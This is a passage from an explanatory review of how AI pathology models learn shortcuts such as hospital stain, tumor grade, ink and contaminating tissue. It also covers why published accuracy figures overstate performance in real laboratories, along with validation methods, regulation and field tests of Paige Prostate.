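To keep the hospitals separate, the team wrote a program that assigns each hospital to one of three groups while keeping the share of patients with the feature nearly equal across groups. It matched the ordinary split exactly for 32 of 58 features. For seven features, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed, it was off by more than ten patients in some group.

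This kind of split gives a more realistic score, but it doesn't stop a model from learning hospital cues. It can also overcorrect, because a real link between tissue and outcome that exists at only one hospital will disappear along with the false ones. Part of the drop for the rare mutations could also be due to chance.

### Predicting a mutation from the tumor's grade

Keeping hospitals apart doesn't help when the misleading cue is in the tumor itself. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood et al., 2026) examined models that predict biomarkers, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. Biomarkers here are mutations and other molecular features that guide treatment. They tend to occur together, and some are more common in high-grade tumors, so a model can score well on one biomarker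 by detecting another or by detecting the tumor's grade.

To test for this, they grouped the patients separately by tumor grade, by the number of mutations in the tumor, and by the status of other biomarkers, then measured the AUC within each group. As with the two hospitals, if 80% of high-grade tumors and 20% of low-grade tumors carry a mutation, and the two grades are equally common, a model that detects only grade has an AUC of 0.80 overall and 0.50 within either grade.

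The figures below come from the team's replies to reviewers, which the journal published. For the two breast cancer rows, the researchers trained a separate model for each grade.

| Prediction | AUC, all cases | AUC, within a grade |
|---|---|---|
| *TP53* mutation, breast cancer | 0.84 | about 0.73 |
| Estrogen receptor, breast cancer, White patients | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
| *TP53* mutation, endometrial cancer, Cancer Genome Atlas | 0.86 | 0.77 (high grade) |
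| *TP53* mutation, endometrial cancer, outside collection | 0.74 | 0.60 (high grade) |

The remaining performance was mostly better than chance, so the models had learned something beyond grade. The drop also has other causes, because a model trained on one grade has fewer cases to learn from and testing only on similar tumors removes the easy comparisons. The results show that grade contributed to the headline scores, but the fall from 0.84 to 0.73 doesn't measure exactly how much.

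According to the University of Warwick's statement on the study, *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology*, the models scored just over 80% on certain tasks, while the tumor's grade alone scored about 75%. Pathologists already report the grade, so the models add about five percentage points on those tasks.

Grade is part of the disease, so it is a more reliable cue than a hospital's dye, but its link to a mutation can differ from one set of patients to another. One *TP53* model had an AUC of 0.70 on high-grade endometrial cancers in the Cancer Genome Atlas and 0.36, which is worse than guessing, on those in the outside collection. Dawood and colleagues attribute the drop to *TP53* mutations being more common in high-grade tumors in the first collection than in the second. That can't be the whole explanation, because every tumor in the comparison was high-grade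 and an AUC doesn't depend on how common the mutation is. Other cues, or a small number of cases, probably contributed.

Mixing up two biomarkers can affect treatment. In colorectal cancer, mutations in the gene *BRAF* often occur alongside microsatellite instability, a sign that the tumor can't repair certain errors in its DNA. Instability suggests that immunotherapy will work, while a common *BRAF* mutation is treated with drugs that block that gene's protein. The models' AUC for each biomarker fell substantially when the researchers held the other constant. A model that detects the combination could lead doctors to choose the wrong drug for a patient who has only one of the two.

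A reviewer asked whether the particular models were at fault. The team had already used two kinds, including the attention model of Lu and colleagues. They then added predictors built on a foundation model, including one trained to predict all the biomarkers together, and found the same pattern.

### Ink, faded dye and the shape of the specimen

Ink is the standard example of a shortcut in pathology. *SliDL*, a paper on software for preparing slides, warns that pathologists' marks often indicate cancer, so a model may learn to recognize the marks instead of the cancer. How much this shortcut helps a model depends on how unevenly the ink is spread between slides with and without cancer.

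Socolovsky, López and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient deep neural networks for cancer detection on histopathology* that their training set of about 1,300 colorectal slides had ink on 35% of the slides with tumor and 26% of those without. A model using only ink to predict tumor would have an AUC of about 0.545, barely above chance. The researchers judged the difference too small to matter and kept the slides, partly because removing every slide with artifacts would have discarded much of the data; folds alone appeared on 61% of slides. They seem to have been right, since the model reached an AUC of 0.99 on slides from the Cancer Genome Atlas, where they found no pen marks.

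In less evenly collected slides, ink marks can reveal the diagnosis. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the 2025 protocol for a large study of prostate biopsies, includes a Swedish cohort whose pathologists consistently marked cancers. The researchers exclude any slide from that cohort that has ink but a benign diagnosis, or cancer but no ink, because the mismatch suggests an error in the records. This is a sensible check on the labels, but it leaves ink and cancer in perfect agreement, so a model could identify cancer in this cohort from the ink alone unless the developers also hide the ink. As a safeguard, the protocol includes testing on slides from laboratories and scanners that supplied no training data.

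The clearest evidence that such a cue can change a diagnosis comes from skin photographs, not tissue slides. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* describes a public dataset in which colored patches appeared only beside benign lesions. Inserting a patch next to a malignant lesion could change the model's answer to benign. Painting over the patches in the training images reduced the effect. Chest X-ray models have likewise learned to use chest drains and hospital markings as cues.

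The outline of the tissue can show what kind of specimen a slide came from. *iQC* (Schaumberg, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) presents a program that distinguishes needle biopsies from larger specimens, such as a whole prostate, using simple measurements of the tissue's width, area and proportions. The program's AUC was 0.98 on a public set of prostate slides. If a training set took its cancers mainly from removed prostates and its benign tissue mainly from biopsies, a model could tell cancer from benign tissue by shape alone.

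The researchers didn't test whether that happens to cancer models. They used specimen type as a check on slide quality, reasoning that a program that can't find the tissue properly can't tell a thin strand from a block. The AUC was at least 0.997 at four of the five US Veterans Affairs medical centers and 0.71 at the fifth. The fifth center's slides dated from 2000 to 2007, and the dye had faded so badly by the time they were scanned in 2023 that a pathologist thought the laboratory should remake them all. If a study had pooled the five centers, and the fifth center's patients had more cancer than the others', paleness would have predicted cancer.

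### Tissue from another patient

A fragment of one patient's tissue can end up on another patient's slide after sticking to an instrument or floating in the water bath where technicians collect the sections. Studies have found such fragments, which pathologists call floaters or contaminants, on up to 3% of slides, averaging 1 square millimeter in size. A pathologist who reads 80 to 100 slides a day sees two or three of them, according to Northwestern University's *When lab-trained AI meets the real world, 'mistakes can happen'*, and learns early in training to disregard them.

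Irmakci, Nateghi and colleagues (2024), in *Tissue Contamination Challenges the Credibility of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether models, too, disregard contaminating tissue. They trained four attention models, three on placentas and one on prostate biopsies, then added tiles of other tissue, such as bladder, bowel or blood, to the patient's own. They didn't change or cover any of the patient's tissue, so all the information needed for a correct answer remained. A dose of 10% means ten foreign tiles for every 100 of the patient's.

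The first placental model, which looked for damaged blood vessels, had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.74. This fell to 0.69 with 1% prostate tissue and close to chance with 10%. Prostate, blood and umbilical cord made the model miss damage, while bladder, small bowel and fallopian tube made it report damage that wasn't there.

Another model estimated how many weeks a pregnancy had lasted, with an average error of 1.63 weeks. Adding bladder tissue raised that to 2.37 weeks. The abstract gives the dose as 10%, but the results section of the 2023 preprint gives 2.37 weeks at 5% and 3.36 weeks at 10%, so the effect may be larger than the abstract suggests. At 30%, the estimates were off by almost seven weeks, yet the R², a measure of how closely the estimates track the true ages, fell only from 0.75 to 0.72. The bladder tissue had lowered all the estimates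 by a similar amount, leaving the placentas in nearly the right order, so a study that reported only R² would have missed the problem.

The prostate cancer model wrongly flagged 20 of 314 cancer-free biopsies when no foreign tissue was present. The researchers then added ten bladder tiles to every biopsy, choosing those that the model gave the most attention, an area of 0.033 square millimeters. With these tiles added, the model flagged 306 of 316 biopsies, or 97%.

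That figure is a poor guide to how often a laboratory would see such an error. The researchers chose the ten tiles because the model had already singled them out, so the test was closer to a deliberate attack than to an accident. The "bladder" tissue was also a low-grade tumor, so the model was partly right to detect abnormal growth on the slide. Each foreign tissue came from a single slide, so tissue from a different bladder might have had a different effect.

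The tests with randomly chosen tiles are a fairer guide. When bladder tiles were added at a 10% dose, the model flagged about 51 of the 314 cancer-free biopsies (16%), up from 6%. That dose is realistic for a biopsy, because a fragment of 1 square millimeter adds about 8% to the tissue area of a core 12 mm long and 1 mm wide. If 3% of biopsies were contaminated, and every contaminant misled the model as much as the bladder tumor did, the model would raise about three more false alarms per 1,000 cancer-free biopsies, on top of the 64 it already raises. The true increase is probably smaller, since the other tissues caused fewer errors.

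Some of the inserted contaminants also occur in routine practice. Laboratories often receive loose blood with a placenta, and it can make up a third of the tissue on the slide, which is a dose of 50%. When blood was added, a model that sorts placental lesions mistook normal placentas for ones with clots. It misclassified four cases as clots before any blood was added, about 26 at a dose of 20% and 64 at 70%. A prostate biopsy needle can pick up bowel if it goes in through the rectum and skin if it goes in between the legs, so a hospital that changes its technique also changes what appears on its slides. Irmakci and colleagues also cite two earlier studies in which such errors occurred naturally. In one, a floater on one of 80 lymph node slides led a model to report cancer. In the other, a model called a pancreas sample cancer because the needle had picked up stomach tissue.

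This is good evidence that the gap exists, but not that cleaning caused it. The team doesn't report removing contaminated slides from the training data. Each model learned from one kind of specimen, and any stray fragments were too rare and varied for the model to learn from them.

### Clean the slides or leave them alone?

Cleaning a dataset removes shortcuts but creates gaps in the training data. Suppose a collection has 1,000 slides with tumor, 600 of them inked, and 1,000 without tumor, 100 of them inked. The developers could respond in three ways.

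| Choice | Slides left | AUC from ink alone | What the model learns about ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 2,000 | 0.75 | It usually means cancer |
| Remove every inked slide | 1,300 | 0.50 | Nothing |
| Remove inked tumor slides until about 10% of each group has ink | 1,444 | 0.50 | It means nothing |

The balanced set is the best of the three here, and it keeps more slides than cleaning does. The same approach works for hospitals when researchers collect both cancers and benign cases from each one. Howard and colleagues recommend that researchers at least report how the outcome varies between the hospitals in a dataset and, if the variation is large, test a tool at individual hospitals before using it.

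Removing artifacts is also safe if the same filter runs on every slide the model later processes. The *SliDL* software does this with a small network that labels each tile as tissue, background or artifact. The filter can make mistakes, though. Schaumberg and colleagues ran HistoQC, a widely known quality checker, on 3,736 slides from the Veterans Affairs centers. With default settings, it found no tissue on 89.9% of them. After they adjusted the settings, that fell to 16.7%. They were promoting a competing program, but the size of the difference shows that a laboratory needs to check a filter on its own slides. Filtering can also remove the evidence needed for a diagnosis if ink or a bubble covers the only tumor.

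Quality checks can also remove patients. Discarding the faded slides would have excluded most of one medical center's cases from any study, along with whatever was distinctive about the people treated there. If the laboratory still has the tissue blocks, it can cut and stain new sections, as the pathologist advised, which corrects the paleness without losing patients.

Stain normalization helps somewhat. In Howard and colleagues' tests, the share of features that became undetectable when the hospitals were kept apart fell from 36% to 17.5% with the best method. They recommend it even though the network could still recognize the hospital afterwards. Grayscale versions hid the hospital best but probably also discard color that carries information about the disease.

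Developers can fill gaps in the training data by adding the missing material back. Irmakci and colleagues cite a study in which training on images with artifacts made a model more robust to them without making it worse on clean images, and they suggest doing the same with the most troublesome foreign tissues. They are skeptical of using a second model to screen for contaminants, because it would have to recognize every tissue and disease, and a model that good would make the specialized one unnecessary. This seems too strong, because a screening model for prostate biopsies only has to detect that a fragment isn't prostate, not identify its disease. The anomaly detector for stomach and colon biopsies managed something similar. It would be harder to keep the screening model from rejecting rare prostate cancers.

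Balancing is also limited because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no cues can combine in 1,024 ways, and a fully balanced set would need cases with and without the disease for each. Dawood and colleagues consider such coverage impractical for biomarkers with existing collections. Developers can also balance only the cues they know about, and Howard and colleagues expect that slides from different hospitals differ in ways the study's measurements of color and texture didn't capture.

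## Why do published accuracy figures miss these failures, and which tests find them?

In *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, McGenity, Clarke and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 studies in which a model diagnosed disease from whole-slide images. They pooled the 48 studies with enough data and estimated a mean sensitivity of 96.3% and a mean specificity of 93.3%. But they judged that 99 of the 100 studies had at least one area where the risk of bias was high or unclear, or where the results might not apply to ordinary patients. *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology*, a 2026 review, cites almost the same sensitivity and specificity as evidence of strong accuracy.

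### What is inside the averages

Case selection was the most common weakness. McGenity and colleagues rated its risk of bias as high or unclear in 42 of the 48 pooled studies (88%), often because the researchers had not taken cases at random or consecutively, or had not explained how they chose them. An "unclear" rating can mean only that a paper left out the method, so some of the 42 studies may not have hand-picked their cases. In 33 studies (69%), the reviewers had similar doubts about how the researchers tested the model. Some had no outside test, and others didn't make clear whether they had kept training and test data apart.

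The breakdown by type of study looks reassuring at first.

| Models in the pooled analysis | Mean sensitivity | Mean specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on whole slides | 95% | 88% |
| Scored on tiles | 91% | 90% |
| With external validation | 95% | 92% |
| Without external validation | 91% | 87% |
| Data from one source | 89% | 88% |
| Data from three sources | 93% | 92% |
| Cancer (48 of 50 models) | 92% | 89% |

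Models with external validation did better than models without it, the opposite of what we would expect if accuracy falls on unfamiliar slides. But many papers published raw counts only for their internal test, so part of the "with external validation" row describes the developers' own data. Teams that arrange an outside test may also be better funded and more careful. The comparison of tiles with slides is weak because the two rows contain different models for different diseases. A specificity of 90% is also far worse for tiles than for slides, because false alarms add up across a slide's thousands of tiles.

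Every row in the table is below the headline figures, including the row for cancer, which covers nearly all the models. The rows appear to be plain averages, while the headline figures come from a statistical model that probably averages on a scale that spreads out scores near 100%, so a few poor results lower them less than they would a plain average. This standard way of pooling studies describes a typical published result, which is four or five points above the plain average.

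Many of the tests were also small, with a median of 113 slides among studies that reported the number. If 56 of those slides show disease and the model finds 54, its measured sensitivity is 96%, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 88% to over 99%. Results from small tests vary a lot by chance, and McGenity and colleagues think studies with poorer results are probably missing from the literature, which would raise the published average further.

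### Testing on the collection that supplied the training data

Many teams test a model only by cross-validation, which splits one collection into parts and uses each in turn for testing, as Howard and colleagues did with their three groups of patients. *A comprehensive study on cervical cancer diagnosis using deep learning*, a 2026 review, found that more than 65% of the studies it covered had used only this kind of test on data from a single source. Cross-validation prevents a model from being scored on its own training images. But if the compilers left out frozen sections or doubtful cases, those are missing from every part, and the score can't reflect them. The CAMELYON16 model that performed so badly in New York would have scored well in any number of such tests.

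A cruder error is to put tiles from one patient in both the training and test sets. Nir, Karimi and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Evaluate Performance of a Classifier*, measured how much this matters. They used 333 small tissue cores from 231 men whose prostates had been surgically removed. Six pathologists marked benign tissue and three grades of cancer on the cores. The team cut the cores into non-overlapping tiles and trained the same kind of network to recognize cancer, changing only how they divided the tiles between training and test sets.

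| What the team kept together when splitting | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (tiles split at random) | 97.8% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| All tiles from one core | 86.7% | 87.2% | 87.7% |
| All tiles from one patient | 85.8% | 86.3% | 85.5% |

The error rate was 2.2% with the random split and 14.2% when the test patients were new to the model. Having more training tiles doesn't explain the difference, because the error rate was still only 3.2% when the researchers trained on half the tiles, again split at random. With a random split, the network could match a test tile to training tiles from the same man, but a laboratory's next patient has no tiles in the training set.

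Splitting tiles at random, so that the same patient can appear in both the training and test sets, inflates accuracy by an amount that depends on the task. *AI slipping on tiles* (Bussola, Maggio and colleagues, 2019) compared random splits with splits that kept patients apart. Telling 11 organs apart was so easy that the split made almost no difference (99.9% accuracy against 99.8%). Keeping patients apart lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 91.5% for recognizing heart failure in heart muscle, and from 94.0% to 64.4% for naming the eight kinds of breast lesion in the BreakHis dataset. BreakHis has only 82 patients, or about ten for each kind of lesion, so recognizing the patient is probably almost as good as recognizing the disease. More than 40 papers had used BreakHis, and Bussola and colleagues suspect that a fair number of them made this error.

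The researchers also check for the leak by giving each patient a random diagnosis, labeling all of that patient's tiles with it, and training as usual. The labels are then unrelated to the tissue, so a fair test should score no better than chance, and anything higher measures the leak.

Some public collections cannot be split fairly because their images have no patient identifiers. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* (2026) uses one such archive, with 1,224 images from 230 patients. At about five images per patient, any split will almost certainly put images from some patients in both the training and test sets.

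The error also affects newer models that answer written questions about slides. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, traced patient codes through the public training and test sets. Every patient in one widely cited test set also appeared in a popular training set. In another collection, the compilers' own split put 83% of the test patients in the training set as well. The researchers then tested one published model and found it 3 to 8 points more accurate on patients from its training data. An advantage on those patients is believable, but its size is uncertain. The largest gap, 7.5 points, rests on 14 items from new patients, so a single answer changes the accuracy on that group by seven points.

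Keeping patients apart still leaves the cues that identify a hospital, which call for the hospital-preserving splits described earlier.

### Labels, exclusions and the choice of score

A model's score can also be misleadingly high when the same expert labels both its training and test data. In a second experiment, Nir and colleagues trained a separate network on each of six pathologists' labels and compared its grades with those of all six. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Five of the six networks agreed best with the pathologist whose labels they were trained on. For example, the network trained on the third pathologist's labels scored between 0.40 and 0.61 against the other pathologists but 0.64 against the third, which is the only score a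 study with that one expert would have reported.

Training on the majority vote of all six experts gave an overall agreement of 0.60, compared with 0.38 to 0.58 for training on a single expert's labels. The gain over the best single expert is only 0.02, but a developer with one expert has no way to know whether that expert's labels would give 0.58 or 0.38.

Removing doubtful cases raises the score without changing the model, as the example of the 100 prostate biopsies showed. Readers can calculate the limits of this effect only if the paper reports how many cases were removed. Suppose researchers collected 1,000 cases, dropped 100 and reported 95% accuracy on the other 900, which means the model got 855 right. Its accuracy on all 1,000 would be 85.5% if it got every dropped case wrong and 95.5% if it got every one right. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end if the dropped cases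 were ones that experts disagreed about.

The slide-level AUC doesn't show how many false alarms each slide contains, as the Linköping results demonstrated. A pathologist who read 80 of those cancer-free axillary slides in a day and took three seconds to dismiss each of the about 35 false marks per slide would spend more than two extra hours working. The AUC also averages over every cutoff, including many that no laboratory would choose. A hospital that can't tolerate missed cancers needs the specificity at 99% sensitivity, which the AUC doesn't give.

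### Case mix and prevalence

A test set can differ from a laboratory's specimens in prevalence and case mix, which are easy to confuse. Prevalence is the share of specimens that have the disease. It affects how likely a positive result is to be correct, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Case mix is the proportion of each disease, look-alike and specimen type, and a change in it alters the sensitivity and specificity themselves.

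The positive predictive value is the share of flagged specimens that really have the disease. With prevalence p,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The table applies the review's averages, 96.3% and 93.3%, to 1,000 specimens.

| Share with the disease | Diseased specimens flagged | Healthy specimens flagged | Share of flags that are right |
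|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 482 | 34 | 93.5% |
| 20% | 193 | 54 | 78.2% |
| 5% | 48 | 64 | 43.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 66 | 12.7% |

When a test set has equal numbers of cancers and benign cases, nearly every alarm is correct. Where one specimen in 100 has the disease, seven of every eight alarms from the same model are false, though the model is no worse. A laboratory that knows its own prevalence can work this out before buying. The rarer the disease, the less likely a cleared specimen is to have it, and at 1% prevalence only about one cleared specimen in 2,500 does.

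The same arithmetic affects other laboratory software. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a model designed to detect blood tubes labeled with the wrong patient's name. In a simulation where these errors were realistically rare, the model's positive predictive value ranged from 1% to 67%, depending on the cutoff.

The effect of case mix needs a different calculation. Suppose a model finds 99% of large tumors and 70% of tiny ones, and clears 98% of plain benign tissue but only 80% of inflamed or shrunken benign tissue that looks like cancer. In a curated test, 10% of the tumors are tiny and 5% of the benign specimens are look-alikes. In the laboratory, 40% of the tumors are tiny and 30% of the benign specimens are look-alikes.

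| | Curated test | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 96.1% | 87.4% |
| Specificity | 97.1% | 92.6% |
| Share of flags that are right, if half have the disease | 97% | 92% |
| Share of flags that are right, if 5% have the disease | 64% | 38% |

A buyer who used the published sensitivity and specificity and adjusted only for prevalence would expect 64% of flags to be correct, but in the laboratory only 38% would be. The buyer can't calculate an adjustment for case mix unless the developers publish results for each kind of tumor and benign tissue. An AUC doesn't solve this, because it also depends on case mix.

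### Consecutive cases, and results for each kind of case

The most direct remedy for selection is to test on every case a laboratory received in some period. Homeyer and colleagues suggest collecting cases until there are enough, for example over a year, and taking the images at the point in the workflow where the tool would run. If the laboratory rejects blurred scans before that point, the test set should leave them out too. This design restores the look-alikes, doubtful diagnoses, artifacts and unlisted diseases in their real proportions. Ianni and colleagues tested their skin system this way.

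Such a test needs many specimens when the disease is rare. To measure a sensitivity near 95% to within 5 percentage points either way, researchers need about 73 diseased cases. If 5% of specimens have the disease, that takes about 1,460 consecutive specimens, and if 1% do, about 7,300. Each one needs a reliable diagnosis, ideally from several pathologists. A reasonable compromise is to add a set of rare cases from the archives and report its results separately, because pooling the two sets would bring back the artificial proportions.

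A single average can hide poor performance in a group of patients. Homeyer and colleagues call this hidden stratification and cite performance differences of more than 20% between subsets of the same test set. Reporting results by diagnosis and specimen type would have shown that the Linköping model performed poorly on lymph nodes from axillary dissections. But each subset needs enough cases, and at 73 diseased cases per subset, ten subsets require 730. Researchers also need searchable records of each patient's specimen type, tumor type and earlier treatment.

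### Several laboratories, then the laboratory itself

Testing a model in several laboratories shows whether differences in staining, scanners or patients reduce its accuracy. Rescanning the same slides on a second machine isolates the scanner's effect and needs no new diagnoses. Adding a laboratory takes more work because it has to sign privacy and data agreements, find the slides and often scan them. Homeyer and colleagues found that studies typically used fewer than five sites and fewer than five types of scanner. They also recommend that an independent body keep the test slides unpublished, because developers may tune a model to any public set, even by accident.

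Success at a few laboratories doesn't show that a tool will work at most others. If it works well in three laboratories picked at random, it could still fail in as many as 63% of all laboratories (the upper 95% confidence limit). With five laboratories the limit is 45%, and it takes about 30 to bring it below 10%. In practice the sites aren't picked at random, and a laboratory that volunteers for a study probably has better equipment than most.

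Each laboratory has to test the finished tool on its own past cases before anyone relies on it. If 20% of its prostate biopsies show cancer, about 365 consecutive biopsies would contain the 73 cancers needed. The laboratory already has the diagnoses on file, so most of the work is scanning slides and reviewing cases where the tool disagrees with the diagnosis. Archived slides can be faded, though, and the test covers only the scanner and stain in use at the time.

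A silent trial comes closer to daily work. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines it as testing a model on new cases in its intended setting without affecting patient care. Pathologists work as usual and don't see the output. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026), silent trials capture factors that past data may miss, including case mix, variation in how staff acquire the images, and workflow. In pathology, workflow could include a second set of sections that arrives a day after the first, or a case that the scanner skips.

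A silent trial requires a live connection to the laboratory's computer systems, approval from an ethics board, and months in which the tool helps nobody. Because pathologists never see the tool's output, the trial can't show how they will respond to it. The output is usually compared with the pathologist's signed report, which may itself be wrong. A panel should review the cases where the two disagree and a random sample of those where they agree, because reviewing only the disagreements would favor the tool, as in the New York study.

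These trials have no common standard. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review, led by the university's own researchers, which found that teams differ hugely in how they run the trials and which measures they use.

### Monitoring after the tool goes live

A verified tool can perform worse when conditions at a laboratory change. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* recommends watching for changes in performance after a new scanner, staining protocol, software version or patient population is introduced.

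The easiest way to monitor the tool is to count how many specimens it flags each week. This catches a surge in false alarms quickly but is nearly useless for detecting missed cancers. At the review's average sensitivity and specificity, a tool looking for a disease present in 1% of specimens would flag 7.6% of them. If its sensitivity fell from 96% to 80%, it would flag 7.4%, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary week-to-week variation.

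To find misses, a pathologist has to read some of the slides that the tool cleared. Finding one miss takes about 2,500 cleared specimens while the tool works properly, and about 460 after the collapse. This check needs no extra reading in a laboratory where pathologists still read every slide, provided someone records the disagreements, but it does in one that uses the tool to skip slides. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review of medical AI in general, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt or retire their models.

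### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

When the US Food and Drug Administration authorized the first AI software for pathology for sale in 2021, it also set requirements for later products of the same kind. According to Homeyer and colleagues, the test cases have to represent "the entire spectrum of challenging cases" and cover several operators, scanners and clinical sites. The developer has to report results for relevant subsets and list the limits of the data on the product's label. These requirements address several of the problems above. But a developer could meet them with a chosen set of difficult specimens, and they don't require consecutive cases in their natural proportions or a silent trial.

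Authorization is also weak evidence of benefit to patients. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports an analysis of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Only 2.5%, or about 34, were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow new patients, and researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness. The count covers all of medicine, and a search of public registries can miss unregistered studies.

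In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, asking for comments on testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year. Neither step creates a new requirement.

The European Union regulates pathology software under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. Developers have to show that the tool is accurate and has a clinical benefit, but Homeyer and colleagues found no specific requirements for the test data. The text of the EU's AI Act goes further. The 2021 proposal they reviewed asked for test data that were "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which no real collection of slides could fully satisfy. The act became law in 2024, but its duties for AI in medical devices don't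 apply before August 2027.

Professional bodies give more practical advice, though it is voluntary. The Digital Pathology Association's *Recommendation Statement for the Validation, Implementation, and Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Silberman, Parwani and colleagues, 2026) recommends that laboratories validate the scanning and the algorithm separately, so that a fault in one isn't mistaken for a fault in the other. It also recommends checking that results agree between scanners before assuming that a tool works on all of them, rigorously assessing accuracy in real-world settings, and clearly describing each algorithm's limits.

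The College of American Pathologists has a 2013 guideline, updated in 2022, on checking that pathologists reach the same diagnosis on a screen as on glass. It concerns the scanned image, so a laboratory that follows it still has to test any AI tool separately. *Whole-slide imaging in hematopathology* (2026) points out that the update excludes cytology, so it does not cover smears of blood or bone marrow.

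### Entering use without these tests

The rules mostly govern products for sale, and a hospital can build its own diagnostic AI. In March 2025 a federal court struck down an FDA rule that would have extended device regulation to tests that laboratories develop and use themselves. General laboratory quality rules still apply to these tests. EU law also lets a hospital make and use its own diagnostic devices without the approval required for commercial products, if it runs a quality system and meets other conditions.

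This can work well where a laboratory has the staff for it. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (Janowczyk, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) describes how Geneva University Hospitals, which scans more than 230,000 slides a year, validates and documents its tools. A small department that downloads a published model has no such process, and its pathologists may never see results broken down by specimen type.

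Older commercial tools can also be in use without outside review, because makers could declare most diagnostic software compliant themselves before the current EU regulation took effect in 2022. Transition rules from 2024 let many of those products stay on sale until the end of 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on their risk class, as long as the maker has applied for a full review. A laboratory can also run an authorized tool on a specimen or scanner that the label doesn't mention, and the evidence behind the authorization doesn't cover that use.

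RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to close part of the gap in American regulation by writing separate rules for models that academic medical centers build and use themselves. The rules would regulate these models without treating them as commercial devices. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the idea.

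## How have pathology tools done in working laboratories?

Few teams have published the kinds of test that the previous section recommends, and most of them ran a tool on a laboratory's past cases, where its output could not affect anyone's care. The best-studied tool is Paige Prostate, which the FDA authorized in 2021. Paige developed it from Campanella and colleagues' 2019 system and trained it the same way, on prostate biopsies from Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center with no outlined regions. The tool labels each slide "suspicious" or "not suspicious" and marks the most suspicious spot with a crosshair.

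### Paige Prostate in Connecticut and Brazil

Perincheri, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *An independent assessment of an artificial intelligence system for prostate cancer detection*, ran the system on 1,876 needle cores from 118 consecutive patients at Yale, without adjusting it for the hospital. Yale's pathologists had already diagnosed the patients from glass slides.

By those diagnoses, 489 cores had cancer or suspicious glands. The tool flagged 443 of them (90.6%) and cleared 1,353 of the other 1,387 cores (97.6%). The abstract gives 97.7% and 99.3%, because the researchers reviewed the 80 disagreements and removed or reclassified most of them. They dropped 16 cancers with unreadable scans, most of them out of focus. They counted 19 other misses as agreements because the scanned section didn't contain the abnormal tissue. They also accepted 22 of the 34 false alarms as justified, six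 of them only after the tool's marking led the reviewers to the spot.

Not counting the 19 against the tool is fair, since no tool can find tissue that isn't in the image. Dropping the blurred scans is harder to defend, because laboratories produce blurred scans. The tool checks for images unlike its training slides, but that check caught only seven of the 16. If Yale had let the tool decide which cores its pathologists read, they would have read 31% of the cores and missed 14 with cancer, nine because the scans were bad and five even though the scans were in focus. The researchers calculate that at least two patients with cancer would have received a benign report.

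Two of the five in-focus misses were foamy gland carcinoma, a variant whose cells look harmless, and another was a cancer that hormone treatment had altered. The tool caught at least one other foamy gland cancer. In four of the five patients, it also flagged larger or higher-grade cancer in other cores.

In Brazil, da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Independent real‐world application of a clinical‐grade automated prostate cancer detection system*, tested a tool on archived slides of 579 biopsy regions from 100 consecutive patients. The tool missed cancer in two regions but flagged every patient who had cancer. It also flagged 27 cancer-free regions, more than half of which contained atrophy (shrunken glands). Its specificity was 93% per region but 78% per patient, because one false alarm in any region is enough to flag a cancer-free patient. With about six regions per patient, specificity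 would have fallen to 65% if errors were independent, so the false alarms probably clustered in certain patients.

The tool also flagged 11 regions that two pathologists had agreed were benign, but where further stains showed small cancers or suspicious glands, none larger than 0.7 mm. This changed the diagnosis in four patients, although the cancers that mattered most to those diagnoses were low-grade, which doctors often monitor instead of treating.

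The Brazilian paper estimates that the tool would cut diagnostic time by 65.5%. This equals the share of regions that the tool cleared (379 of 579), so the estimate seems to assume that pathologists would skip all of those regions and that every region takes equally long to read. A later review, *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, reports the figure as if it were a measured result. *Deployment of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Oral Pathology* lists the study as a prospective one with 1,200 cases, though the study used archived slides from 100 patients. Both the Yale and the Brazilian papers have "independent" in their titles, and both include Paige among the researchers' affiliations.

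### Live use in three English hospitals

In November 2021 the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the National Health Service (NHS), rated the evidence for Paige Prostate as low to moderate and called for studies of British patients. The Articulate Pro study was already starting. It is the only study in this section in which pathologists used the tool while diagnosing patients.

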